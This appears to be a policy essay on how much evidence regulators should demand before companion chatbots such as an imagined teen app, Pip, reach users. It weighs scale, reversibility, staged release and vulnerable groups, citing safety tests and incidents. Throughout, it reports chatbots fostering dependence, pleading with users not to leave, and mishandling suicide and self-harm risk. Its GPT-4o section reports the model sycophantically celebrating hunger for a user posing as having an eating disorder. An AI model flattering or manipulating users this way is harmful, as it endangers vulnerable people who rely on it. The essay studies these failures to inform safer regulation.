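Even Claude Sonnet 5 showed at least one harmful behavior in 47% of conversations. The worst results came when the widow, who had a plan for suicide, talked to a Character.AI character designed as a bully. A rule that protected only children would not have covered this case. GPT-5.4, which counted the harmful behaviors, came from the same company as one of the products. Experts checked the definitions it used, but apparently not its individual ratings.

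The most detailed test of teenagers' conversations is also the newest. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations based on 106 scenarios that clinicians had written. They ran each scenario in several versions, in which the teenager might accept help, refuse it or push back. They also ran everything twice, once with no special instructions and once with a prompt that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first. An AI judge scored the conversations on 22 criteria:

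| What the chatbot got wrong | Failures without the prompt | Failures with the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All criteria | 43% | 25% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of it, so these rates are higher than the chance of failure in a single conversation. The judge also agreed only moderately well with clinicians on the quality of the relevant replies. The differences between rows are still informative, because the prompt worked well when the chatbot had to stop doing something but hardly at all when it had to detect a hint or respond properly to self-harm.

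Without the prompt, failures on mental health diagnosis and substance misuse also rose by about 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back against a refusal. A developer that tests only first replies would miss this increase, and a desperate teenager may be especially likely to keep asking.

A developer can't rely on a model being new as evidence that it is safe. In the SAFE-Teen test without the prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate, at 14%, but another recent model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest, at 62%. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied conversations donated by 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI judge rated about one in five of the 15,555 health conversations as high-risk. That share rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India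 and Nigeria. People may have brought harder questions to newer models, so the rise doesn't prove that the models got worse.

### How a good average can hide harm

An average can hide harm to vulnerable users as well as to heavy ones. Suppose 500 of Pip's 10,000 users have a history of self-harm, and that over six months Pip lowers their well-being by 10 points on a 100-point scale while raising everyone else's by 2. Average well-being still rises by 1.4 points.

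An ordinary trial of 1,000 typical users might not reveal the problem, because only about 50 would have a history of self-harm, with 25 using Pip and 25 in the comparison group. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimate for this group would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so a true loss of 10 points could easily look like chance. With 200 such teenagers, the margin would be about 5.5 points. The developer could recruit 4,000 typical users to get that many, but it would be much cheaper to seek out teenagers with a history of self-harm and monitor them closely.

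The same advice can also be safe for one person and dangerous for another. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had an AI judge rate answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money. Without any information about the user, the judge rated the answers about 5 out of 7, or "safe". When told that the user was highly vulnerable, for example in debt, ill and isolated, it rated the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe".

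Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found the same effect with real people. They gave the judge a profile of each user based on their earlier conversations, and about one in four conversations that had looked safe was unsafe for that user. Safety ratings changed the most for fitness advice. A suggestion to fast, for example, is usually harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

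An AI judge may overestimate danger after reading about someone's problems, so the size of these effects is uncertain. But a developer that reports only an average safety score leaves out the results that matter most to vulnerable users. A regulator should ask for separate results for the groups most likely to be harmed, with enough people in each group for the results to be useful.

### Finding out who is vulnerable

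A developer often doesn't know which of its users are vulnerable. Suppose 10% of Pip's users stand to lose 9 units and the rest 1, and each could gain 1. If the developer could tell them apart, it could launch for most users at 50% and wait for 90% before admitting the others. If it can't, the average loss is 1.8 units and the formula gives a single threshold of 64%, which is too strict for most users and far too lax for the vulnerable ones. There are three main ways to deal with this:

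| Approach | Whom it fails to protect | Whom it wrongly restricts | Privacy cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age checks | Vulnerable adults, and teenagers who get past the check | Adults who seem younger than they are | Low for a typed birth date, high for a face scan or ID |
| Risk detection | People who hide their distress or only hint at it | People whose jokes, stories or research look like distress | High, because the company analyzes intimate conversations |
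| Designing for the most vulnerable user | People with problems the designer didn't foresee | Everyone who would have used a removed feature safely | Almost none |

Many age checks are easy to get past. Only nine of the 25 chatbots that Brewster and colleagues examined had an age check, and it could be as simple as entering a date of birth. Four of Clark's ten bots asked users to confirm that they were adults, but then readily talked to users who said they were much younger. Stricter checks produce different errors. CaraComp's *Age Verification Failures* (2026), an article from a company that sells face recognition, says that age estimates from a face can be wrong by a year or more, and that adults who fail the check usually have to show ID.

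OpenAI tries to detect minors itself. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, Constantin (2026) reports that since August 2026 the company has been moving every user it identifies as under 18 to a version that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. The SAFE-Teen results suggest that even perfect age detection would not prevent every failure, since a quarter of the results were still failures when every chatbot's prompt correctly identified the user as a teenager.

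Age is also a crude proxy for vulnerability. *The Watchtower Imperative* lists five factors that turn a system's behavior into harm, such as difficulty disengaging or the risk that AI will replace human contact. It rates four of them as elevated after 65, more than at any other stage of life. Yet age checks are nearly always designed to find children.

Risk detection responds to a person's situation, but it misses many risks. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, cite a 2025 test in which the best moderation system missed about one in three risky conversations between young people and AI. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a Common Sense Media test of ChatGPT for Teens. A tester posing as a 13-year-old talked about cutting herself, and another conversation included a plan to "end it". After an hour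 of such conversations, OpenAI had sent no alert to the linked parent's account.

A more sensitive detector would produce more false alarms. Suppose 100,000 teenagers use Pip and 1,000 of them are in danger in a given month. A detector that catches two-thirds of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 2% of the others would send about 670 correct alerts and 1,980 false ones. Some alerts would also do harm, for example by revealing to an abusive father what his daughter had said about him. Mock and colleagues note that teenagers often fear that confiding in a professional will lead to a call to their parents, so alerts could also discourage them from mentioning suicide.

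Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could close the gap in safety by explaining their own circumstances. They added up to five facts about the user to each question, including the facts that people said they would be most likely to mention, but part of the gap remained. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest using the chat history, since it usually contained the information needed to avoid the harm. But the company would then be keeping what amounts to a medical file on each user, and New York's limits on chatbot memory would rule this out for minors.

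Designing for the most vulnerable user means that no one has to identify which users are vulnerable. Saha and colleagues argue that systems that protect the people least able to protect themselves tend to make everyone safer. Childproof medicine caps, for example, protect children and take most adults only a few extra seconds to open. But people with arthritis, who are vulnerable in a different way, find them hard to open, so American pharmacists can supply an ordinary cap on request.

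A similar mixture is probably best for chatbots. Few people would miss a chatbot's pleas not to leave, so developers can remove these for everyone. Adults might reasonably want romantic role-play or blunt information about drugs, so an age check makes more sense for those. Risk detection is worth having as a backup, provided the chatbot then responds well. In the SAFE-Teen study, detecting a risk made little difference unless the model also planned what to do about it.

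### The charge of paternalism

Some people object that rules made for vulnerable groups exclude and patronize them. Saha and colleagues describe how research on children's online safety first focused on parental controls and monitoring, but later studies argued that such restrictions undermine young people's autonomy and trust. Sobowale and colleagues report that young people from marginalized groups, who often have less support from others, are more likely to turn to chatbots for support. A rule that kept them from using chatbots would remove one of their sources of support.

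This objection is strongest for adults. A depressed 40-year-old can sign a mortgage and refuse medical treatment, so it would be demeaning to bar them from a chatbot because of a diagnosis. The objection is much weaker against requiring developers to study depressed users or remove manipulative features, since neither requirement stops anyone from using the product. But if the law withholds a chatbot until the study is finished, depressed people still lose access to it.

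*Deploying the Precautionary Principle to Protect Vulnerable Populations* (Smith, Komparic and Thompson, 2020) describes the same problem with medicines in Canada. Nearly 24% of the drugs in one review turned out to have a serious safety problem after approval, and health authorities receive reports of fewer than 10% of adverse reactions. Drug trials often exclude children, pregnant women and older people, so these groups face the most uncertainty when a drug goes on sale. Presuming that an approved drug is safe therefore puts them at extra risk.

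Smith and colleagues want regulators to actively look for problems in vulnerable groups and act on weaker evidence when they find them. The threshold formula supports acting on weaker evidence. If a product should reach a group only when the chance that it is good is above 90%, the regulator should restrict it for that group once the chance that it is bad exceeds 10%, compared with 50% for ordinary users in the earlier example. Smith and colleagues also argue that the manufacturer should bear more of the burden of proof after approval, although independent researchers may need to run the studies.

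Smith and colleagues don't think precaution always favors restriction. A strict version of the precautionary principle could force a drug off the market because it is dangerous for most patients, even if a vulnerable minority still benefited from it. They suggest prominent warnings as a milder alternative, and say a weaker version of the principle could tolerate more risk when patients have no other treatment.

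The best answer to the charge of paternalism is to ask the people affected how much risk they would accept. A regulator deciding about Pip could ask teenagers who have been lonely or depressed how they would weigh relief now against the chance of becoming dependent, and use their answers to help set *B* and *H*. Those answers could lower the evidence threshold as well as raise it, though the regulator would still have to decide how much weight to give the views of a 14-year-old.

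## How the number of users changes the evidence needed

The formula for the evidence threshold gives the same answer for a chatbot with 10 million users as for one with 1,000, though it seems natural to demand stronger evidence when there are more users. Suppose Pip, the imaginary companion chatbot for teenagers, has a 70% chance of being good, and each user gains 1 unit if it is good and loses 1 if it is bad. Launching Pip is then worth 0.4 units per user on average, or 400 units for 1,000 users and 4 million for 10 million. Extra users multiply the possible benefit and the possible harm equally, so the threshold stays at 50%.

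This result assumes that Pip's effect on each user doesn't depend on how many others use it, which may be false for a companion. If one girl in a class talks to Pip every evening, her classmates can still call each other, but if most of the class does, even a boy who has never used Pip may find nobody free to talk. The harm would then grow faster than the number of users, and the threshold would rise.

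A regulator might also dislike having the outcome for every user depend on a single product. Ten thousand unrelated chatbots with 1,000 users each would include about 7,000 good chatbots and 3,000 bad ones. One chatbot with 10 million users has the same expected value but a 30% chance of being bad for all of them. Someone who thinks one enormous failure is worse than many small ones can reasonably ask for more certainty about the single chatbot, but the formula doesn't include that preference.

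### How much a study is worth

The number of users matters a great deal when a regulator decides how much to spend on finding out whether a product is good. Without a study, launching Pip is worth 0.4 units per user. A perfect study would let the regulator launch Pip only if it was good, which is worth 0.7 units per user. The study itself is therefore worth up to 0.3 units per user, and its total value grows with the number of users:

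| Study | Chance a good Pip passes | Chance a bad Pip passes | Value for 1,000 users | Value for 10 million users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 300 | 3 million |
| Fairly accurate | 80% | 20% | 100 | 1 million |
| Weak | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0 |

If the perfect study cost the equivalent of 100,000 units of benefit, it would be worth running for any product with more than about 333,000 users. The weak study is worthless however many users the product has, because it can't change the decision. Even if Pip failed it, the chance that Pip was good would still be 61%, so the regulator would launch it.

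The total loss from delay also grows with the number of users. Suppose Pip would be on sale for five years, and the gains and losses above are for each year. Waiting one year for a perfect study gives up 0.4 units per user and gains 0.3 in each of the other four years, or 1.2 in total, so the wait is worthwhile. Waiting three years gives up 1.2 units per user and gains only 0.6, so it isn't worthwhile. These conclusions hold for both 1,000 and 10 million users because the total gains and losses grow in the same proportion. A large number of users therefore justifies a more expensive study but not a longer wait, which is a good reason to study a product while a limited number of people use it.

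### The rule of three

Small trials miss rare harms. If a harm affects a share *r* of users, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* users is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is about *e*^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So if a study of *n* users finds no cases, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about:

3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It shows how much harm a clean result can leave undetected:

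| Users studied without a case | Highest rate still plausible | Cases at that rate among 10 million users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

A company with 1,000 users may never see a harm that affects one user in 100,000, while a company with 10 million users should expect 100 cases.

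The rule works only for harms that hardly ever happen without the product. Some teenagers attempt suicide whether or not they use chatbots, so researchers have to compare rates. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 teenagers would suffer some serious harm in a year without Pip, and 20 in 100,000 would with it. A trial would need about 235,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling. Nobody is likely to run such a trial before launch, so requiring one would amount to a ban.

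Simulated users make it easier to look for rare failures. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published more than 50,000 conversations between simulated people in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of the relevant conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o and some other older models. Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide.

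That is progress, but 50,000 conversations across 77 variants is only about 650 each. If a model made no dangerous mistakes in 650 conversations, its true rate could still be almost 0.5%. At that rate, a chatbot that had a million conversations a week with suicidal people would mishandle about 4,600 of them. The real rate is probably lower, because Transluce designed many of its simulated users to be difficult. A developer could also run 300,000 simulations, though these wouldn't measure effects on real users.

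### One update for everyone

A mistake in a language model can reach every user within a day, whereas a human counselor's mistakes affect that counselor's clients. OpenAI began sending a GPT-4o update to ChatGPT users on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of OpenAI's first statement.

The update made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which credits Bloomberg, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

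OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a frank account of what went wrong. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including one that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Before launch, automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured it. OpenAI trusted the users' approval over the testers' doubts and later admitted that "this was the wrong call."

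A larger trial of the same kind wouldn't have helped. People often like flattery, so asking 100 times as many users would only have measured more precisely how much they liked it. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Because OpenAI controlled the model centrally, it could fix the mistake quickly. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Retraining thousands of counselors with the same bad habit could have taken years. But one bad reply can hurt someone in crisis within minutes, and users may remain dependent on a chatbot after the version that made them dependent has been replaced.

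OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. That is a problem for laws such as California's SB 1119, which requires a new risk assessment only when an operator substantially modifies a chatbot. A developer that sincerely thought an update was minor could skip the assessment. It would be safer to put every update to a widely used chatbot through a short standard test that includes sycophancy, and require a full assessment if the update did worse than the version it replaced.

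### Counting users in crisis

Even rare problems affect many people when a product is this popular. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week. Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the shares for suicide and psychosis into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users:

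| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* put ChatGPT's users at 1.2 billion. If all of them used it every week and the shares hadn't changed, about 1.8 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning or intent and 840,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania. The shares may well have changed, because they are more than a year old and OpenAI has since replaced its models.

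These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis. Many of these people would have been suicidal or psychotic anyway. Some may have turned to ChatGPT because they were in crisis, and it may have helped them.

The counts are also uncertain, because OpenAI has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If its detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, those errors would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points. The detector must also miss some people, so the true number could be higher or lower.

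However, the figures are a strong reason to test how ChatGPT responds. If 1.2 million people a week have conversations that suggest suicidal planning and ChatGPT responds badly to 1% of them, it fails 12,000 people a week, whatever caused their distress. In OpenAI's tests, 91% of the updated model's replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm met the company's standards, up from 77%. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the model's failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower than 9%.

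To find out whether ChatGPT changes the number of people in crisis, OpenAI would have to run an experiment, for example by giving a less flattering version to a random group of users. With about 4 million people in each of two groups, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% fall in the share of users who have suicidal conversations. The two groups together would be only 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025. But OpenAI would also need to survey users, because a version that seemed cold might lower the count by discouraging them from mentioning suicide.

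### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer first admits a small group of users and expands only if the results meet rules it set beforehand. This limits how many people a bad product can reach. For Pip, the stages might be:

| Teenagers admitted | What the stage could reveal | When to stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 for six months | Whether Pip helps on average | Users do worse than teenagers still on the waiting list |
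| 30,000 for six months | Harms that affect about 1 in 10,000 | Independent doctors attribute one serious injury to Pip |
| 300,000 for a year | Harms that affect about 1 in 100,000 | They attribute more than three serious injuries to Pip |

If the developer admits teenagers in random order, those still waiting provide a comparison group. The developer could start with typical users, then admit a small, closely monitored group of teenagers with a history of self-harm before opening Pip to all teenagers with that history. Each stage has to last for months, because the effects of using Pip for half a year can't be seen after one day, even with a million users.

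Deciding in advance how many injuries are too many is uncomfortable, but otherwise the company will decide later, when it has customers to lose and a strong incentive to explain injuries away. Preset rules also guard against false alarms. If a company makes ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Requiring stronger evidence at each check can bring that chance below 5%.

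OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update on a small number of users was already a simple staged release. It failed because the company measured whether people liked the model. Even a good measure of safety will involve some judgment. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so a stopping rule should specify who judges a reply or an injury and what happens if the judges disagree.

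### Is this testing on the public?

A staged release exposes people to a product that nobody has shown to be safe. In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) object that companies already do this to people who don't know they are test subjects. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Uber had switched off the car's factory-installed emergency braking to test its own software.

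Millar and Heppner don't want to stop all public testing or require randomized trials. They propose three protections from medical research:

- **Informed consent:** People should know that they are part of an experiment, what it is for and what the risks are, and have a real chance to opt out. The usual terms of service wouldn't be enough.
- **Standard of care:** A test shouldn't take away safeguards that already work, as Uber's did.
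- **Reports of harm:** Companies should report side effects, and could agree to halt a test if harms passed a set threshold.

Pip's developer could meet these conditions by getting permission from both the teenager and a parent, keeping crisis referrals on in every version, and publishing its stopping rules. But consent wouldn't cover everyone affected, such as a girl whose best friend stops calling her because of Pip.

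The objection applies even more strongly to an ordinary launch. Releasing Pip to 10 million teenagers at once also tests it on the public, but with more people at risk, no comparison group and no agreed stopping point. A staged release is better, provided the developer has already done the tests that don't need real teenagers.

### Who should hold the data

Companies hold most of the data that would show whether a released chatbot is safe, so outside tests are easy to dispute. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that more than a dozen new test accounts produced no alerts to parents. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report of a Reuters story. Common Sense Media, which runs the institute, answered that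 it had linked some of the accounts for long enough.

OpenAI could settle much of this argument by publishing how many alerts it sends and how quickly. If the alerts were active, a dozen failures in a row would be strong evidence that they usually don't work. But outsiders with a dozen accounts would be very unlikely to find a fault that affects one family in 10,000.

A company's own summary isn't enough either. OpenAI also reported that nearly half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes, and presented this as a sign that its measures work. Without a group that saw no reminder, nobody can tell how many would have stopped anyway. A company that holds the data may also be unable to keep up with it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep pace with the disturbing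 messages it has to review.

Transluce's study shows that companies can share useful data without handing over everyone's conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymized information about how people use their chatbots for mental health, and Transluce published its transcripts and a template of its agreements with companies. But OpenAI and Anthropic took part voluntarily, and a company with worse results could refuse.

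In a staged release, the developer could keep the raw conversations, while an independent committee would see the results for each group and could stop the expansion. Large drug trials often use such committees. The regulator should receive the committee's reports, and outside researchers should be able to check anonymized data. A June 2026 draft of SB 1119 included a process for giving qualified researchers aggregated audit data, but totals alone might hide harm to a small group.

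### Should small companies have lighter duties?

A $2 million trial costs $2,000 per user for a chatbot with 1,000 users but 20 cents per user for one with 10 million. The June draft of SB 1119 required annual risk assessments and audits no matter how few users an operator had. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that American Innovators Network, which represents startups, complained that these requirements were disproportionately expensive for small companies. TechNet, a technology trade group, argued that outside audits don't necessarily make products safer than strong internal testing.

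The startups are right that an expensive study can cost more than it is worth when few people use a product. But a chatbot that encourages self-harm is just as dangerous to a girl who uses it whether it has 5,000 users or 50 million. Having few users also doesn't make a product more likely to be good. If the threshold for Pip's users is 90% and Pip has only a 70% chance of being good, it should stay off the market even if its developer can't afford a trial.

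The best compromise is to give every developer the duties that cost little and to scale the expensive ones with the number of users. Every developer can run simulated crisis conversations, stop its AI from pleading with users not to leave, and report serious injuries. Only a developer with many users can study harms that affect one user in 100,000, and a startup with 5,000 users couldn't detect them however much it spent.

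User numbers are a better measure of size than revenue, because a free app can have millions of teenage users and earn very little. SB 1119, which delays audits according to revenue, could miss such an app. The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires annual risk assessments and independent audits from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Counting each app's users separately would still miss some large risks. If 2,000 small companies each built a companion app on the same language model and attracted 5,000 users, one faulty update to the model could reach 10 million people without any app crossing a threshold. The model's developer should therefore count users across all these apps and pay for the large studies, while each startup tests what it has added.

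A small app can also grow large within weeks, long before a six-month trial could finish. A regulator could let a startup launch after basic tests but cap its number of users until it had evidence from the next stage. The startup wouldn't have to pay for a large trial before it had customers, but it would need more evidence to grow from 5,000 teenage users to a million.

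## How reversibility changes the evidence needed

A regulator can approve a product on weaker evidence if it can undo the decision later. If Pip, the imaginary companion chatbot for teenagers, turned out to harm its users, a regulator could order it off the market within a day, but that wouldn't bring back a teenager who had died, and it might distress others who had come to rely on Pip. How much evidence a regulator should demand before launch therefore depends on how much of the harm would stop if the product were withdrawn, and on what anyone would learn by waiting.

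### The value of waiting

Economists first worked this out for wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity. Suppose nobody yet knows how valuable a forest is. The owner can leave it standing this year and still clear it next year, but can't undo the clearing after learning that the land was worth more as a forest.

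Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument as a model with two periods. If *D* is the second-period value of developing the land and *P* that of preserving it, the value of keeping the choice open is:

E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

E is the expected value. The first term is what the owner can expect from learning the truth and then choosing, and the second is what the owner can expect from choosing now. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns something can always ignore it. The difference doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

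Suppose Pip has a 60% chance of being good. In each period it brings 10 units of benefit if it is good and 10 units of harm if it is bad. The expected net benefit of one period with Pip on sale is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units. If the regulator knows by the second period whether Pip is good, and can still act on that knowledge, it will allow Pip only if it is good, so the expected net benefit of that period is 0.6 × 10 = 6 units.

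| Choice | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy now, withdraw Pip if it proves bad | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Wait while a study finds the answer | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Deploy now, with harm that nobody can stop | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Deploying now is better than waiting for the study if the regulator can stop the harm, and worse if it can't. Waiting without a study is the worst choice in the table, even when the harm can't be stopped. A pause is therefore worthwhile only if someone gathers evidence during it, which California's moratorium on chatbot toys doesn't require.

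Irreversibility also raises the evidence threshold. If a one-period study would settle the question, waiting gives up one period of benefit *B* but avoids *n* periods of harm *H*. Deploying a product whose harm can't be stopped is then the better choice only if the probability that it is good is:

*p* > *nH* / (*B* + *nH*)

When the benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50% if the harm can be stopped after one period, 67% if it lasts two periods, and 83% if it lasts five.

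All this assumes that people can learn while they wait. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that the argument weakens when they can learn only by going ahead, as when an oil company must drill in a wilderness to find out how much oil it holds. Similarly, nobody can find out what six months with Pip does to lonely teenagers unless some of them use it for six months. But a small trial may be enough. If 1% of Pip's eventual users tried it first and the rest waited for the result, the plan would be worth 5.98 units per user even if harm to the first group were permanent. That is almost as good as a study with no risk, which is a strong argument for a staged release.

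The value of waiting may matter less than getting the basic estimates right. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes research on Costa Rica's tropical forests, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than valuing the forest correctly. A regulator assessing Pip should put more effort into estimating the benefit and harm than into refining the formula.

### Which harms can be undone

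Few harms are completely reversible or completely irreversible. A cleared forest may grow back with different species, for example. The main harms from AI products also differ in how much would remain after a regulator withdrew the product:

| Harm | What remains after withdrawal |
| --- | --- |
| Death | Everything |
| Effects on a child's development | Unknown. A teenager who missed years of practice at friendship might catch up later |
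| Dependence | Some, and withdrawal may make users feel worse at first |
| Lost control of private data | Any copies outside the company, even if it deletes its own |
| Institutions that dismissed staff | A shortage until they can hire and train replacements |

Suppose a regulator withdraws a bad Pip after one period, but its users still suffer *L* units of harm in the second. Deploying is then worth 8 − 0.4*L* units and waiting for a study is worth 6, so deploying is better only if *L* is below 5. In this example, the regulator should let Pip launch and study it afterwards only if withdrawal would undo more than half of the second-period harm.

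Some of these harms are easy to prevent. A school district that bought a counseling chatbot could keep its human counselors for the first two years, and a developer could store less of what teenagers tell it. Neither step requires knowing whether the chatbot is good. Effects on teenagers' development are much harder to plan for, because nobody knows how large they are or how long they last.

### Slow, cumulative harm

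Some harms build up so gradually that nobody notices when they become serious. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many conversations the chatbot learns which explanations the user accepts, and the user may find it harder to consider others.

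Li and colleagues explain that such harm is easy to overlook because it cannot be traced to a single bad reply and the user may already have been isolated. Researchers also have to decide which changes to measure, over what period and against what baseline.

Very little is known about lasting effects on children. According to *Living with AI Companions*, research on companion chatbots has relied largely on one-off surveys, short experiments and users' recollections. Li and colleagues report that an updated version of the four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that neither the kind of chatbot nor the kind of conversation researchers assigned had a significant effect. They also cite a three-week experiment in which talking to a sycophantic AI made people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions.

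The one-year survey of Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions* offers a hint about reversibility, though it didn't study children. Heavy use at the start had no clear link to users' well-being once the researchers accounted for chatbot use at the end of the year. That would make sense if any harm faded when people cut back. But only 108 of the 439 people in the follow-up had stopped using Character.AI, and the links between use and well-being were very small, so the study could easily have missed a lasting effect.

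Existing studies of child development could provide some answers sooner than new ones. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study recruited nearly 12,000 American 9- and 10-year-olds between 2016 and 2018 and is following them into adulthood. It has data from before today's chatbots existed, which most chatbot studies lack. If it also records participants' chatbot use in enough detail, researchers could check whether heavy users were already struggling before they started using chatbots. It can't show what happens to a child who gets a talking toy at age 4, because its participants are now nearly grown up.

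If a trial of Pip used a waiting list as its comparison group, it would lose that group once those teenagers got Pip, usually after a few months. To study longer effects, the developer could randomly give some users a version without long-term memory and keep the two groups separate for several years. This would show whether one of Pip's riskiest features does lasting harm, though not whether Pip is better than no chatbot.

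### When withdrawal hurts

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for users worldwide. Chatbots that had acted as romantic partners now answered advances with "let's change the subject". Some users were so upset that moderators of Replika forums on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines. On March 24 the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

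*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 12,793 Reddit posts from the weeks before and after the change. The daily share of negative posts rose by about 11 percentage points, but had not risen over the same weeks a year earlier. The share of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose fivefold but was still small, going from 0.13% (4 posts) to 0.65% (63 posts). People who post on a Replika forum are also probably more attached than most users.

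The researchers also ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. If the update turned their companion cold, they rated their mourning at 51 out of 100 on average, compared with 8 if nothing changed. Being able to go back to the old version reduced the rating to 39. These were reactions to an imagined loss, but they suggest that being able to undo an update reduces the distress without removing it.

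OpenAI faced a similar reaction when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Within days it restored paying users' access to the old model. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Lai found that protesters who felt OpenAI had taken away their choice were more likely to talk about their rights.

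OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts about keeping the model, written between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent alternative. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, fewer than one for every 100,000 weekly ChatGPT users, so they show that some people felt a real loss but don't measure how common it was.

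The broadest evidence comes from *Disrupted Companionship*, which covers 30 shutdowns and changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. On average, Reddit users expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts immediately afterwards. Several of these reactions were worse when a change removed the features that sustained a relationship, or when the company did little to help users through it. But the average probably overstates the usual effect, because when a change left the companion available, the researchers included it only if there was a documented backlash. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a comparison in which Replika's change caused stronger signs of loss than the switch to GPT-5, so products built for relationships may be the hardest to withdraw.

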